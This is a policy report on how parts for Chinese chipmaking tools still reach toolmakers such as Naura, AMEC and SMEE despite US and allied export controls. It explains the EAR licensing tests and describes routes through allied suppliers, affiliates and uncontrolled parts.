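# The gap in export controls on parts for Chinese chipmaking tools

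## What chipmaking tools are made of and where Chinese toolmakers get the parts

A chip factory, or fab, turns bare silicon wafers into chips through hundreds of steps. It coats the wafer with a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern into the film, cleans and measures the wafer, and repeats the process. Each kind of step needs its own machine, called a chipmaking tool or, in US rules, semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Tools account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, as the former US official Chris McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. Five companies sell 80 to 85% of chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

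A toolmaker designs and assembles tools but buys much of what goes inside them. In this report, "parts" means both subsystems, which are working modules such as a vacuum pump or a power generator, and components, which are single items such as a valve, a seal or a sensor.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands ban exports of the most advanced chipmaking tools to China. Chinese companies can still buy many of the parts they could use to build similar tools.

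Chinese toolmakers had that access as they developed. Until October 2022, US companies could generally sell them critical parts and expert advice, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. US rules have since cut off much of the American supply, but in November 2025 McGuire still described allied parts as unrestricted unless they were specially designed for a tool under country-wide control. An early analysis, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), listed access to components first among five things that could help China catch up.

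### Inside a plasma etcher

An etcher uses plasma to cut the printed pattern into the layer below. Plasma is a gas with so much energy that some of its atoms have split into ions and electrons.

Etching happens in a vacuum chamber, a machined metal vessel with a replaceable liner that protects it from plasma damage. Pumps empty the chamber and keep running throughout the etch to hold the pressure low and steady and remove waste gas. Edwards, a British subsidiary of Atlas Copco, supplies most of the pumps, according to the market-research firm Yole Group. The Swiss company VAT is a leading maker of vacuum valves.

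A gas-delivery unit feeds in the etching gases through mass flow controllers, which measure the flow and continuously correct it. Japan's Horiba is a major maker of these controllers. A perforated plate called the showerhead spreads the gas over the wafer.

A radio-frequency (RF) generator drives an alternating current through the gas and ignites the plasma. The plasma's electrical behaviour shifts from moment to moment, so a matching network between the generator and the chamber constantly adjusts to it. Without this correction, much of the power would reflect back to the generator. Another power supply, the bias, pulls ions down onto the wafer so that the etcher cuts a vertical trench rather than a round pit. Advanced Energy and MKS Instruments of the United States compete in this market with Switzerland's Comet.

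During the etch, the wafer lies on an electrostatic chuck, a plate that holds it in place with electric charge while heating and cooling channels control its temperature. XP Power and Advanced Energy are the leading makers of the direct-current power supplies for these chucks. Robots move wafers in and out through a transfer module, also under vacuum, that several chambers share. Brooks Automation in the United States and Rorze in Japan make these robots. Sensors monitor the plasma and exhaust gas so that the etch stops when the layer is gone. Inficon of Switzerland and MKS supply most of this monitoring equipment.

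One supplier's part can often replace another's because most of these modules do a standard job and connect through a standard interface. For example, a pump has to reach a given pressure at a given flow and fit a given flange, and a generator has to deliver a given power at a given frequency. The toolmaker must still test the new part and adjust the process around it, which takes time, but it does not have to redesign the etcher. A Chinese toolmaker that loses access to an American generator can therefore try a Swiss one, and after that a Chinese one.

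Toolmakers have less freedom to swap parts in tools for the most advanced chips. According to Yole Group, generators for these chips now switch rapidly between several power levels, and the matching network needs complex algorithms to keep up. A Chinese generator that works well in an etcher for older chips may be no use in one for advanced memory. Yole's analysts also consider the valves with the least vibration and contamination almost a separate ecosystem.

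### Why a lithography scanner is different

A toolmaker cannot easily switch suppliers for three subsystems of a scanner, the tool that prints the pattern: the light source, the optics and the stages that move the wafer and the patterning plate. The common type of scanner uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which a laser produces in a high-pressure gas chamber. A column of lenses shrinks the image, and the stages stay aligned to within a few nanometres while accelerating rapidly. According to McGuire, a lens defect the size of a bacterium would ruin the image. Only a few companies can make such lenses, including Zeiss and Jenoptik in Germany. Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton make nearly all the lasers. ASML and Nikon design their own stages, so there is hardly an open market for them.

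Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML sells, are even harder to build. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that emits EUV light. Mirrors steer the light because lenses would absorb it. *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese research group TOP创新区研究院, notes that Zeiss is the only supplier of these optics and reports Zeiss's own estimate that China needs about 15 more years to build an EUV scanner. Zeiss has a commercial interest in the matter, but its estimate is close to the 10 to 15 years that ASML's chief executive gave in 2024.

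A rule on etcher parts has to cover many more suppliers than a rule on scanner parts, which only a handful of companies make. The etcher suppliers are also spread across several countries, and others could replace them.

### Naura, AMEC and SMEE

Naura Technology Group, a state-backed company founded in 2001, has the widest range of the three, centred on deposition tools, which lay down thin films, and etchers, which cut them. It rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that the state-run China Daily reported in *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The ranking may slightly overstate Naura's position in chipmaking tools, because industry sources told CSIS that solar and battery equipment brought in about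 18% of its revenue.

Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), founded in 2004, is the plasma-etch specialist. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Its factory in Lingang, Shanghai, also makes deposition and inspection tools. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 35% to 6.7 billion yuan and net profit quadrupled to 2.8 billion yuan. The company attributed the increase in profit mainly to larger shipments of high-end etchers for advanced logic and memory chips, along with a one-time gain of about 953 million yuan from asset sales, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). AMEC ranked 13th in the world in 2025.

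Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines, came 20th in the same ranking, according to China Daily (2026), which acknowledged that SMEE is generations behind ASML. China now has around ten lithography developers, according to *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (Yicai Global, 2026). One of them, a Shanghai state firm called Aishengna, began producing immersion DUV scanners in July 2026. It plans to make about five that year and about twenty in 2027, according to TOP创新区研究院, and the first go to Chinese fabs for validation. ASML's comparable figure is 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

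### Progress by type of tool

CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) has the most careful public breakdown of Chinese companies' share of the world market. It puts their 2025 share at 12.6% in chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tools, which polish the wafer flat; 10.2% in etch and clean tools; 9.8% in deposition tools; and 0.2% in lithography.

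CSET's July 2025 analysis covered the five years to 2024, when the Chinese share of etch and clean tools rose from under 3% to almost 9% and the share of deposition tools rose from 2% to 7%. Together, the two analyses show that the Chinese share of etch tools kept growing in 2025 at about its old pace of a little over one percentage point a year. The share of deposition tools grew by 2.4 points, roughly double its earlier yearly average. China's share of ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, fell over the earlier five years but rose 2.8 points in 2025, its largest gain in any fabrication tool. Its share of the tools for assembling, testing and packaging finished chips fell that year.

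Chinese toolmakers are weaker in some advanced tools than the averages suggest. In 2024 Naura had 10% of the world market for physical vapour deposition, up from 1% in 2019, but all Chinese companies together had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition. The most advanced chips require this process, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. In dry etching, which uses plasma, Naura and AMEC each held around 5%, while US companies held 59%.

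These are shares of revenue, based on what toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, which supplements the reports with modelling. CSET calls market share a lagging indicator, and its data leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. More fundamentally, the shares don't show where a tool's parts come from, because the whole price of an AMEC etcher counts as Chinese revenue, including whatever AMEC paid for a foreign generator inside it.

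The local share is higher inside China, but estimates differ depending on whether they count spending or machines. Chinese tools rose from 10% of spending on front-end equipment (which works on the wafer before packaging) in 2021 to 21% in 2025, and from 10% to 37% of spending on etchers, according to figures from the research firm MIR that the trade outlet 芯智讯 carried in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). The Bernstein analysts Lin and Rasgon (2026), in *China Semicap*, also put the share at 21% for 2025, up from 16% the year before. A figure of 35% also circulates, but it counts the machines installed in fabs. The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei for that figure and for a 23% share of new spending. The gap is probably due to price, since a fab can buy several Chinese cleaning tools for the cost of one foreign scanner.

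TOP创新区研究院 estimates that Chinese lithography machines have 18% of the Chinese market, while CSET puts their share of the world market at 0.2%. Differences in what the sources count may also explain this gap, since most of the 18% are low-end models or packaging machines, and CSET counts packaging tools separately.

### How much of a Chinese tool is foreign

The evidence on parts is much thinner, and customs data help little. Nikkei Asia's analysis, which KrASIA carried in *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, found that China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, but fabs made most of those purchases. Customs usually records a vacuum pump or a valve under the tariff heading for pumps or valves, whatever machine it is for.

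The best available estimate is from 2024, when Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain* projected that Chinese suppliers would provide 13.5% of the subsystems used by Chinese toolmakers and fabs that year, for revenue of $391 million. Yole does not state whether the share is by number or by value. If it is by value, as the revenue figure suggests, the whole market was about $2.9 billion and foreign companies had about $2.5 billion of it. The estimate is limited because it is more than two years old in a fast-changing business and because it combines toolmakers with fabs, which also buy subsystems for the foreign tools they already own.

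Yole's analysts wrote that Chinese suppliers were already beating foreign ones on price in vacuum isolation valves, RF generators and matching networks, and they expected robots, pumps and gas-abatement systems to follow. For the most advanced processes, however, buyers in China could not easily find local optical lenses, electrostatic chucks, mass flow controllers or vacuum transfer valves.

A broker's report of June 2026 on the Chinese parts maker Xianfeng Jingke, *深度受益半导体设备多腔化趋势，加热盘业务放量在即* (2026), fits that pattern. The company sells chambers, liners, showerheads and heaters to Naura and AMEC, some for tools that make chips at 7 nanometres and below. The report is optimistic and recommends buying the shares, but it lists electrostatic chucks among the products the company is still developing. A good local machine shop can learn to make a chamber or a liner, which is precision metalwork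 to the toolmaker's drawings, whereas a chuck or a flow controller is the supplier's own product and has to be proven over years of use not to drift or shed particles.

The local share of key components is still relatively low overall, according to CITIC Securities (2026), even though Chinese tools have gained ground. As long as each etcher needs a foreign generator or chuck, selling twice as many etchers means importing twice as many of those parts. Parts shortages are also limiting output. Chinese toolmakers have record orders running into 2027, but slow component deliveries could delay the revenue, as Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*. These delays are weak evidence of foreign dependence, because the shortage is worldwide. Wang (2026), in *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*, traced it to fabs everywhere expanding at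 once.

A toolmaker can therefore claim a high local share and still depend on a few foreign companies. Suppose an etcher has 1,000 parts, and the toolmaker buys 950 of them in China. The etcher is 95% local by number of parts. If the other 50, which include the chuck, the flow controllers and the RF generator, make up 40% of the parts bill, the etcher is 60% local by value. Neither percentage measures dependence. If the chuck supplier stops shipping and no one else makes a good enough chuck, the toolmaker can't ship any etchers once its stock runs out. The same is true of a special seal that costs very little. A generator counted as local may also contain foreign power transistors, which neither percentage would reflect.

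A better measure would be how long a toolmaker needs to qualify a replacement for each foreign part. That might be months for an RF generator in an etcher for older chips, where Chinese suppliers already compete on price, but it is many years for the lens of a DUV scanner.

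## How to tell whether a part needs a US licence

The United States controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most of BIS's controls on chipmaking in China come from three rounds of rules. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for certain advanced tools and for goods that help Chinese companies build tools. A year later BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more tools and revised the other controls. In December 2024 BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which dealt mainly with goods, together with *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which dealt with companies.

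The test below follows the December 2024 text. The next amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerned advanced chips. BIS also planned to close loopholes on subsystems, a White House aim, by the end of September 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Anyone shipping a part should therefore check the current regulations too.

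### Is the part subject to the EAR?

A part made in the United States is subject to the EAR wherever it is. A US-made generator in a Singapore warehouse still counts.

A foreign-made part is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. For China the threshold is normally 25%. Controlled content means US-made items that would themselves need a licence to go to China. Suppose a foreign-made subsystem sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of controlled US content:

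$20,000 ÷ $100,000 = 20%

At a threshold of 25%, the subsystem is outside the EAR. At a threshold of zero, it is inside.

In October 2023 BIS set a zero threshold for one class of DUV scanner. In December 2024 it did the same for two larger groups of goods: certain advanced tools going to any buyer in China, and most other chipmaking equipment going to a company marked Footnote 5 (explained below). The zero threshold applies to these two groups only if the item contains a US-made chip, but one cheap microcontroller is enough. If the $20,000 of US content in the example is all valves and no chips, the threshold stays at 25%.

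A part with no US content can still be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule covers a foreign-made item because its maker, or the maker of a chip inside it, used US technology, software or equipment. The October 2022 foreign direct product rules covered advanced chips and supercomputers. By 2024 BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made chipmaking equipment that depended on US technology, and it added two more rules.

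The China-wide rule covers advanced tools in entries 3B001 and 3B002 of the US control list, including many etchers and deposition tools, when the seller knows they are going to China. The Footnote 5 rule covers most of the remaining equipment in those two entries, along with entries 3B903, 3B991, 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994, apart from a few items such as masks. It applies if a Footnote 5 company is a party to the sale, or if the item will go into equipment that such a company has made, bought or ordered. A part sold to a toolmaker can therefore fall under the rule because a Footnote 5 fab ordered the tool.

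Both rules can cover specially designed components as well as whole tools, but they don't cover a general-purpose part that fits none of the entries. An item that does fit an entry is usually covered if it contains even one chip, because BIS presumes that every chip has passed through at least one tool that depends on US technology. The seller of such an item must resolve that presumption before shipping.

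### The exemption for 33 countries

BIS largely exempted 33 countries' exports from the licence requirements of the two new rules, reasoning that those countries' governments can control the goods themselves. The 33 include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

Under the China-wide rule, a company located in one of the 33 needs no licence unless it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same goes for a company in any other country that applies equivalent controls. The Footnote 5 rule depends on both where the item ships from and where the exporter has its headquarters:

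| Shipped from | Exporter's headquarters | What needs a licence under the Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 countries | Outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | Nothing |
| One of the 33 countries | China | Items in 3B993 |
| South Korea | South Korea | Items in 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Malaysia or Taiwan | One of the 33 countries | Items in 3B993 |
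| Malaysia or Taiwan | Anywhere else, including the United States | Everything the rule covers |

The United States is not one of the 33 countries, so an American company shipping a part from Malaysia faces a wider licence requirement than a Japanese company shipping the same part from there.

The exemption does not cover items that are subject to the EAR for other reasons, such as a US-made pump resold from Japan or a Japanese pump with more than 25% controlled US content.

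### Is the part on the control list?

The Commerce Control List sorts goods into numbered entries, each with its own licence requirements. Goods that are subject to the EAR but fit no entry are classified as EAR99, and a seller can ship them to most buyers in China without a licence.

In October 2022 BIS created an entry, 3B090, for tools essential to making advanced chips. In October 2023 it moved those tools into 3B001 and 3B002 and added others. These controls are country-wide, so a sale to any buyer in China needs a licence. In December 2024 BIS added further tools, including some that etch the deep vertical connections in stacked memory. It also moved seven types, among them certain annealing and cleaning tools, into the new entry 3B993. That entry and another new one, 3B994, cover tools that help make advanced chips but also have ordinary uses. These tools need a licence when they go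 to a Footnote 5 company, but they are not under a country-wide control.

Entry 3B001 also covers components "specially designed" for the tools it lists. One type of etcher, for example, is listed if it has pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and an electrostatic chuck with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Because the entry describes the whole etcher, it covers a generator, valve or chuck sold separately only if the part is specially designed for such a machine.

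The legal definition of "specially designed" first covers parts made for use in a listed tool, then excludes many of them. It excludes a part that is equivalent in function, performance and fit to one already used in lightly controlled or uncontrolled equipment. It also excludes a part that the maker developed for both controlled and uncontrolled equipment, or for no particular machine. For example, it usually excludes a pump developed for both advanced etchers and glass-coating machines, but usually covers a chuck shaped around one advanced etcher.

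This test largely explains why so many parts remain available, since a standard module with several uses is easy to release.

### Will the part go into a Chinese chipmaking tool?

A part with no country-wide control may still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it. This end-use control, in § 744.23(a)(4) of the EAR, applies when a seller knows that an item will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment or components in China. The equipment ranges from the advanced tools in 3B001 to the older types in 3B991.

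The control covers any item that is subject to the EAR "and specified on the CCL", the control list, so it does not cover EAR99 parts. Any entry on the list counts, even one that would not otherwise require a licence for China. For example, an ordinary American chip in entry 3A991 needs a licence if it will control an AMEC etcher, while an American pump that fits no entry does not. This step does not depend on how sensitive the part is or how hard it would be to replace.

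BIS introduced an end-use control on toolmaking in October 2022 and revised it in October 2023. The December 2024 version is no longer limited to front-end equipment, so a buyer can't avoid the control by describing its product as packaging equipment in the same control-list entry. It also clarified how the control treats indirect sales. For example, a listed US valve needs a licence to go to Malaysia if the seller knows that a factory there will build it into a subsystem for AMEC's etchers, even if the finished subsystem is outside the EAR. The control also covers the foreign factories of toolmakers headquartered in China.

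A temporary general licence relaxes the control for foreign companies that have parts made in China. If Lam Research or Tokyo Electron orders a component from a machine shop in Suzhou, for example, suppliers can send the shop certain less restricted items without an individual licence. The company directing the work must be headquartered in the United States or a partner country and must not be majority Chinese-owned. The general licence does not cover parts for Naura's or AMEC's own tools. Under the December 2024 text, it expires on 31 December 2026. BIS had already extended part of it by a year.

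### Is the buyer on the Entity List?

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. For most of the Chinese chip companies that BIS added in December 2024, the requirement covers every such item, including EAR99 parts.

BIS added 140 names that month. Most were toolmakers and their subsidiaries, including ACM Research's Shanghai company, Piotech, Hwatsing and Skyverse. The others included suppliers of gases and wafers, chip-design software companies, fabs and investment firms. Naura Technology Group was among the additions, along with eight other companies with Naura in their names. Anyone supplying them with items subject to the EAR needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

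The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMEE to the Entity List in December 2022. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* cited SMEE's acquisition and attempted acquisition of US-made items. The December 2024 changes did not alter SMEE's entry.

In December 2024, BIS removed AMEC from the Validated End-User programme, which lets approved companies in China receive certain goods without individual licences, but did not add it to the Entity List. AMEC had asked to leave the programme. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't removes China's chip toolmaker AMEC from the list* reported that AMEC "remains" on the Entity List after the Pentagon dropped it from a separate list of Chinese military companies. That is probably a mistake, since AMEC is unlikely to have kept its validated status until December 2024 if it had already been on the Entity List.

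BIS added another 82 names in two sets of revisions in March 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports no additions from October 2025 to 26 June 2026. A seller still has to search the current list on the day of shipment. It also has to check whether the rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones is in force, because BIS suspended that rule for a year in late 2025.

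Footnote 5 is an extra mark on an Entity List entry. In December 2024 BIS gave it to 16 organisations involved in, or at risk of becoming involved in, making advanced chips. They are mainly fabs and research centres, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and several of its subsidiaries. BIS did not give the mark to the toolmakers Naura, AMEC or SMEE, so the Footnote 5 rule affects them mainly through their customers, when a listed part is going into a tool that SMIC has ordered.

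BIS also published eight new red flags, which are warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. Three of them bear directly on the identity of a parts buyer:

- The order comes from a distributor with no factory, for equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs for the user.
- A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List.
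- A new customer wants something that the supplier designed or modified for a former customer now on the list.

Another sign concerns the presumption about chips inside foreign-made items. The other four concern an ordinary fab ordering advanced equipment, doubts about an item's licence history, requests to service a tool that someone has upgraded, and a fab building physically connected to an advanced one. These signs matter because many of the rules depend on what the seller knows, which under the EAR includes what it has reason to know.

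### Are US persons involved?

American citizens, permanent residents and companies may need a licence even when the item is outside the EAR. The October 2022 rules restricted their support for advanced chipmaking in China. In October 2023 BIS revised the controls to make it easier for Americans to work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. In December 2024 it aligned the chipmaking equipment covered by these controls with the advanced tools that are controlled country-wide.

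The restriction covers only those foreign-made parts that meet the specifications for those advanced tools, whoever the buyer is. An American sales manager at a foreign company could not freely arrange the sale of an advanced etcher to China, but the restriction would not cover an ordinary foreign-made pump, which does not meet the specifications. Separate restrictions cover support for fabs that make advanced chips.

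### Four sales

A US company that makes a radio-frequency generator in Colorado needs a licence to sell it to Naura, and BIS will probably refuse. The generator is subject to the EAR because it is made in the US, and Naura's listing covers everything subject to the EAR. The requirement applies whether or not the generator is on the control list, and whatever kind of etcher it is for.

If the company sells the same generator to AMEC, whether it needs a licence depends on the generator's classification, assuming that AMEC is still off the Entity List. If the generator is anywhere on the control list, the company needs a licence, because AMEC will use it to build etchers in China. If it is EAR99, the company generally doesn't need one, but there is an exception for advanced chipmaking. Any item subject to the EAR, on the list or not, needs a licence if the seller knows that it will be used to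 develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced ones. A supplier that knows its generator is going into one of AMEC's etchers for advanced chips should therefore get advice before shipping, even if the generator is EAR99.

Suppose a Japanese company makes an ordinary vacuum pump and ships it from Japan to Naura. If controlled US content is 25% of the pump's value or less, the company needs no US licence, because the pump is not subject to the EAR and Naura's listing applies only to items that are. A chip in the pump's controller does not change that, because the presumption about chips applies only to equipment and components that fit the relevant entries. Japanese law may still require a permit.

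Whether the Japanese pump needs a licence is less certain if it is specially designed for an advanced etcher. The chip in it would probably make it subject to the EAR under the China-wide rule. The 33-country exemption removes that rule's licence requirement, but the exemption's text does not mention the separate requirement in Naura's Entity List entry. A cautious seller would ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

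In the last case, an American company makes a gas-flow controller at its factory in Malaysia and sells it to Naura. If the controller is a general-purpose model with 20% controlled US content, it is outside the EAR and needs no US licence. The nationality of the factory's owner does not make the part American. Three changes of fact would reverse the answer:

- Controlled US content rises above 25%. The controller is then subject to the EAR, and Naura's listing applies.
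- The controller is specially designed for an advanced etcher and contains a chip. The China-wide rule then applies, and Malaysia is not one of the 33 exempt countries.
- The controller fits an entry for older equipment, such as 3B991, contains a chip, and is going into a tool that SMIC has ordered. The Footnote 5 rule then applies in full because the exporter is American.

The company must also check what it sends to the Malaysian factory. If it ships a US-made valve that is on the control list, knowing that the valve will end up in Naura's tools, the valve needs a licence even though the finished controller does not.

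## How foreign parts still reach Chinese toolmakers

Suppliers in allied countries are probably the largest source of foreign parts still open to Chinese toolmakers. A Japanese company, for example, can ship an ordinary vacuum pump to Naura without a US licence, and Japanese law probably doesn't stop it either. Toolmakers can also get parts through unlisted affiliates and intermediaries, or buy parts that need no licence because no control-list entry covers them. Other parts are already in China, in warehouses and used machines.

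### Allied suppliers

BIS can use the Entity List to restrict sales to particular buyers, but allied governments mostly restrict particular goods. Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea each require export licences for listed goods. The Netherlands and Germany share a common EU list, to which each can add national entries. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's more advanced immersion DUV scanners later that year. Unlisted goods need a licence only in special cases, chiefly when they may serve a weapons programme or a foreign military. Supplying a company that sells etchers to commercial fabs is not clearly one of those cases.

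These governments could add pumps, valves and generators to their lists. So far they have listed tools and the components specially designed for them, so general-purpose parts are not covered, as under the US list, no matter how much a Chinese toolmaker needs them.

In December 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* found that US allies had no comparable controls on selling components to Chinese toolmakers, and warned that this greatly increased the risk of China replacing foreign tools with its own. CSIS expected the 140 new US listings to help, because Japanese and Dutch agencies, which have fewer staff, could consult them when judging licence applications. But companies don't need a licence to sell uncontrolled parts, such as some pumps, so the listings would not help those agencies block such sales.

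Eleven months later, McGuire told Congress that the gap was still open and that Chinese toolmakers had kept buying from allied companies. Japan matters most in this account because it and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems. McGuire knows the subject well from helping develop US technology controls in government, but was arguing for tighter rules and gave no sales figures for parts.

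South Korea is not one of the 33 exempt countries, so US rules already cover many of its specially designed components, though not its ordinary pumps. When CSIS wrote, South Korea had not adopted equivalent controls of its own. CSIS thought Seoul might be content to rely on US rules, since China would then have less reason to retaliate against South Korea.

There is no sign that Japan, the Netherlands or the EU has acted on general-purpose parts since McGuire testified. In February 2026 US lawmakers were still urging the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on subsystems and components, such as electrostatic chucks, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Meeks. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Dutch trade minister was campaigning against a US bill that would impose American controls on allied exports. This evidence is indirect,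 and a government could have added a narrow entry to its control list without attracting much notice, so exporters still need to check the current text.

There is little evidence of actual sales to Chinese toolmakers. The Swiss valve maker VAT reported "ongoing strong demand from Chinese customers" in the last quarter of 2025, when its orders rose 14% from a year earlier to about 305 million Swiss francs. Those customers could be toolmakers building new etchers, or they could be fabs replacing worn valves in American etchers.

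The evidence is better for whole tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, uses sales data that the committee obtained from the five largest toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to Chinese organisations already on a US restricted list fell by 56%, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such organisations more than tripled. ASML's growth is weak evidence that buyers switched from American tools, since no American company makes competing scanners. Tokyo Electron does compete with the American companies, and in 2024 it sold these customers $1.23 billion of equipment, compared with $786 million for all three American companies together.

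Parts makers in allied countries have probably gained business in the same way, since their products can often replace American ones, but the committee's figures do not cover them.

### Unlisted affiliates and intermediaries

An Entity List entry covers the organisation it names. It does not automatically cover a subsidiary that is a separate legal company, so a listed toolmaker could buy parts through a subsidiary that BIS has not named.

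BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended a listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The test applied again at each level of ownership. If a listed toolmaker owned 60% of a trading company that owned 50% of a workshop, sales to either the trading company or the workshop would need a licence, even though the toolmaker's indirect stake in the workshop was only 30%.

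The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, less than six weeks after it took effect. Shortly before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce. China likewise extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months and linked the move to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

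As of early December 2026, Naura's listing still does not extend to its unlisted subsidiaries. The end-use control on toolmaking still applies to sales to them, and so does Naura's own listing if the seller knows that Naura itself will receive a US-made part. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again in January.

Even if it were in force, the rule would miss companies that cooperate without owning one another. The House committee found that one Shenzhen state investment company owned the toolmaker SiCarrier and three fabs linked to Huawei. Listing SiCarrier or any of the fabs would not restrict the others under the ownership test, because none owns another.

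Engineers can also move to a new company. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna, the Shanghai state firm now making immersion DUV scanners, took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate. Corporate records show that Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has two state-owned shareholders. Neither is SMEE, so SMEE's listing would not extend to Aishengna through the Affiliates Rule. A careful supplier should still stop, because BIS treats it as a red flag when a new customer shares technical leaders with a listed company. Potkin's account of the teams rests on one unnamed source, who did not say where the scanner's parts come from.

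Some buyers hide who they are. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms in China to deceive American exporters and keep buying US equipment and components. McGuire named one suspected front, GTX Semiconductor, and said it was meant to get round the restrictions on ICRD, a listed research centre. If a front is convincing enough, the exporter may not have broken the rules.

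Company data show that sales can also shift to new buyers without any deception. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies on a restricted list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee inferred that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with ones the US government had not yet listed, but it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law.

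Lam's figures are stronger evidence than CSIS's unnamed sources, but they concern tools sold mainly to fabs. Neither Lam nor CSIS identifies a Chinese toolmaker that obtained parts through a front company. The method would work as well for valves as for etchers, and valves are easier to move, but this shows only that toolmakers could get parts this way.

### Parts outside the control list

The US end-use control on toolmaking does not cover EAR99 parts. For parts made in the United States, this route is now fairly narrow because, according to McGuire, BIS has listed the vast majority of Chinese toolmakers. AMEC is the important exception, assuming it is still off the list.

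General-purpose parts made abroad can reach Chinese toolmakers much more easily, even from American-owned factories, because they can fall outside the EAR altogether. CSIS found that US toolmakers had greatly expanded production overseas to keep supplying China while technically complying with the law. The December 2024 rules brought many of the tools made overseas back under US control, but not ordinary pumps and valves.

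Most of the tools that the three leading US toolmakers sold to China in 2024 probably came from their factories and warehouses outside the United States, including by the Southeast Asian routes that KrASIA described. Chinese customs recorded about $2 billion of direct US-origin equipment shipments in 2025, down more than 34% on the year, according to Tom's Hardware. That implies roughly $3 billion in 2024, when the three companies sold more than $20 billion of tools to China by McGuire's count. The two figures may not cover quite the same goods, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain. Parts makers with foreign factories could supply China in the same way, though these figures do not show whether they do.

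BIS can also widen this route without much publicity. In the December 2024 rules, it invited companies to suggest control-list entries it might drop from the toolmaking control. It also answers individual companies' questions in advisory opinions, most of which stay private. Industry sources told CSIS that these opinions had considerably expanded legal exports of chipmaking tools to China. Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has cleared particular parts in the same way.

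The rules clearly leave room for American companies to sell EAR99 parts to Chinese toolmakers without a licence, but no public record shows how many they sell. When a sale needs no licence, there is no application for a congressional committee to examine.

### Stockpiles, spare parts and second-hand machines

US export controls are hard to enforce on goods that have already reached China. A trader in Shanghai legally needs a US licence to resell a US-made generator to Naura, but BIS has little power over a sale between two Chinese companies. CSIS noted that the US government did not expect to enforce even its newest rules against Chinese firms operating in China.

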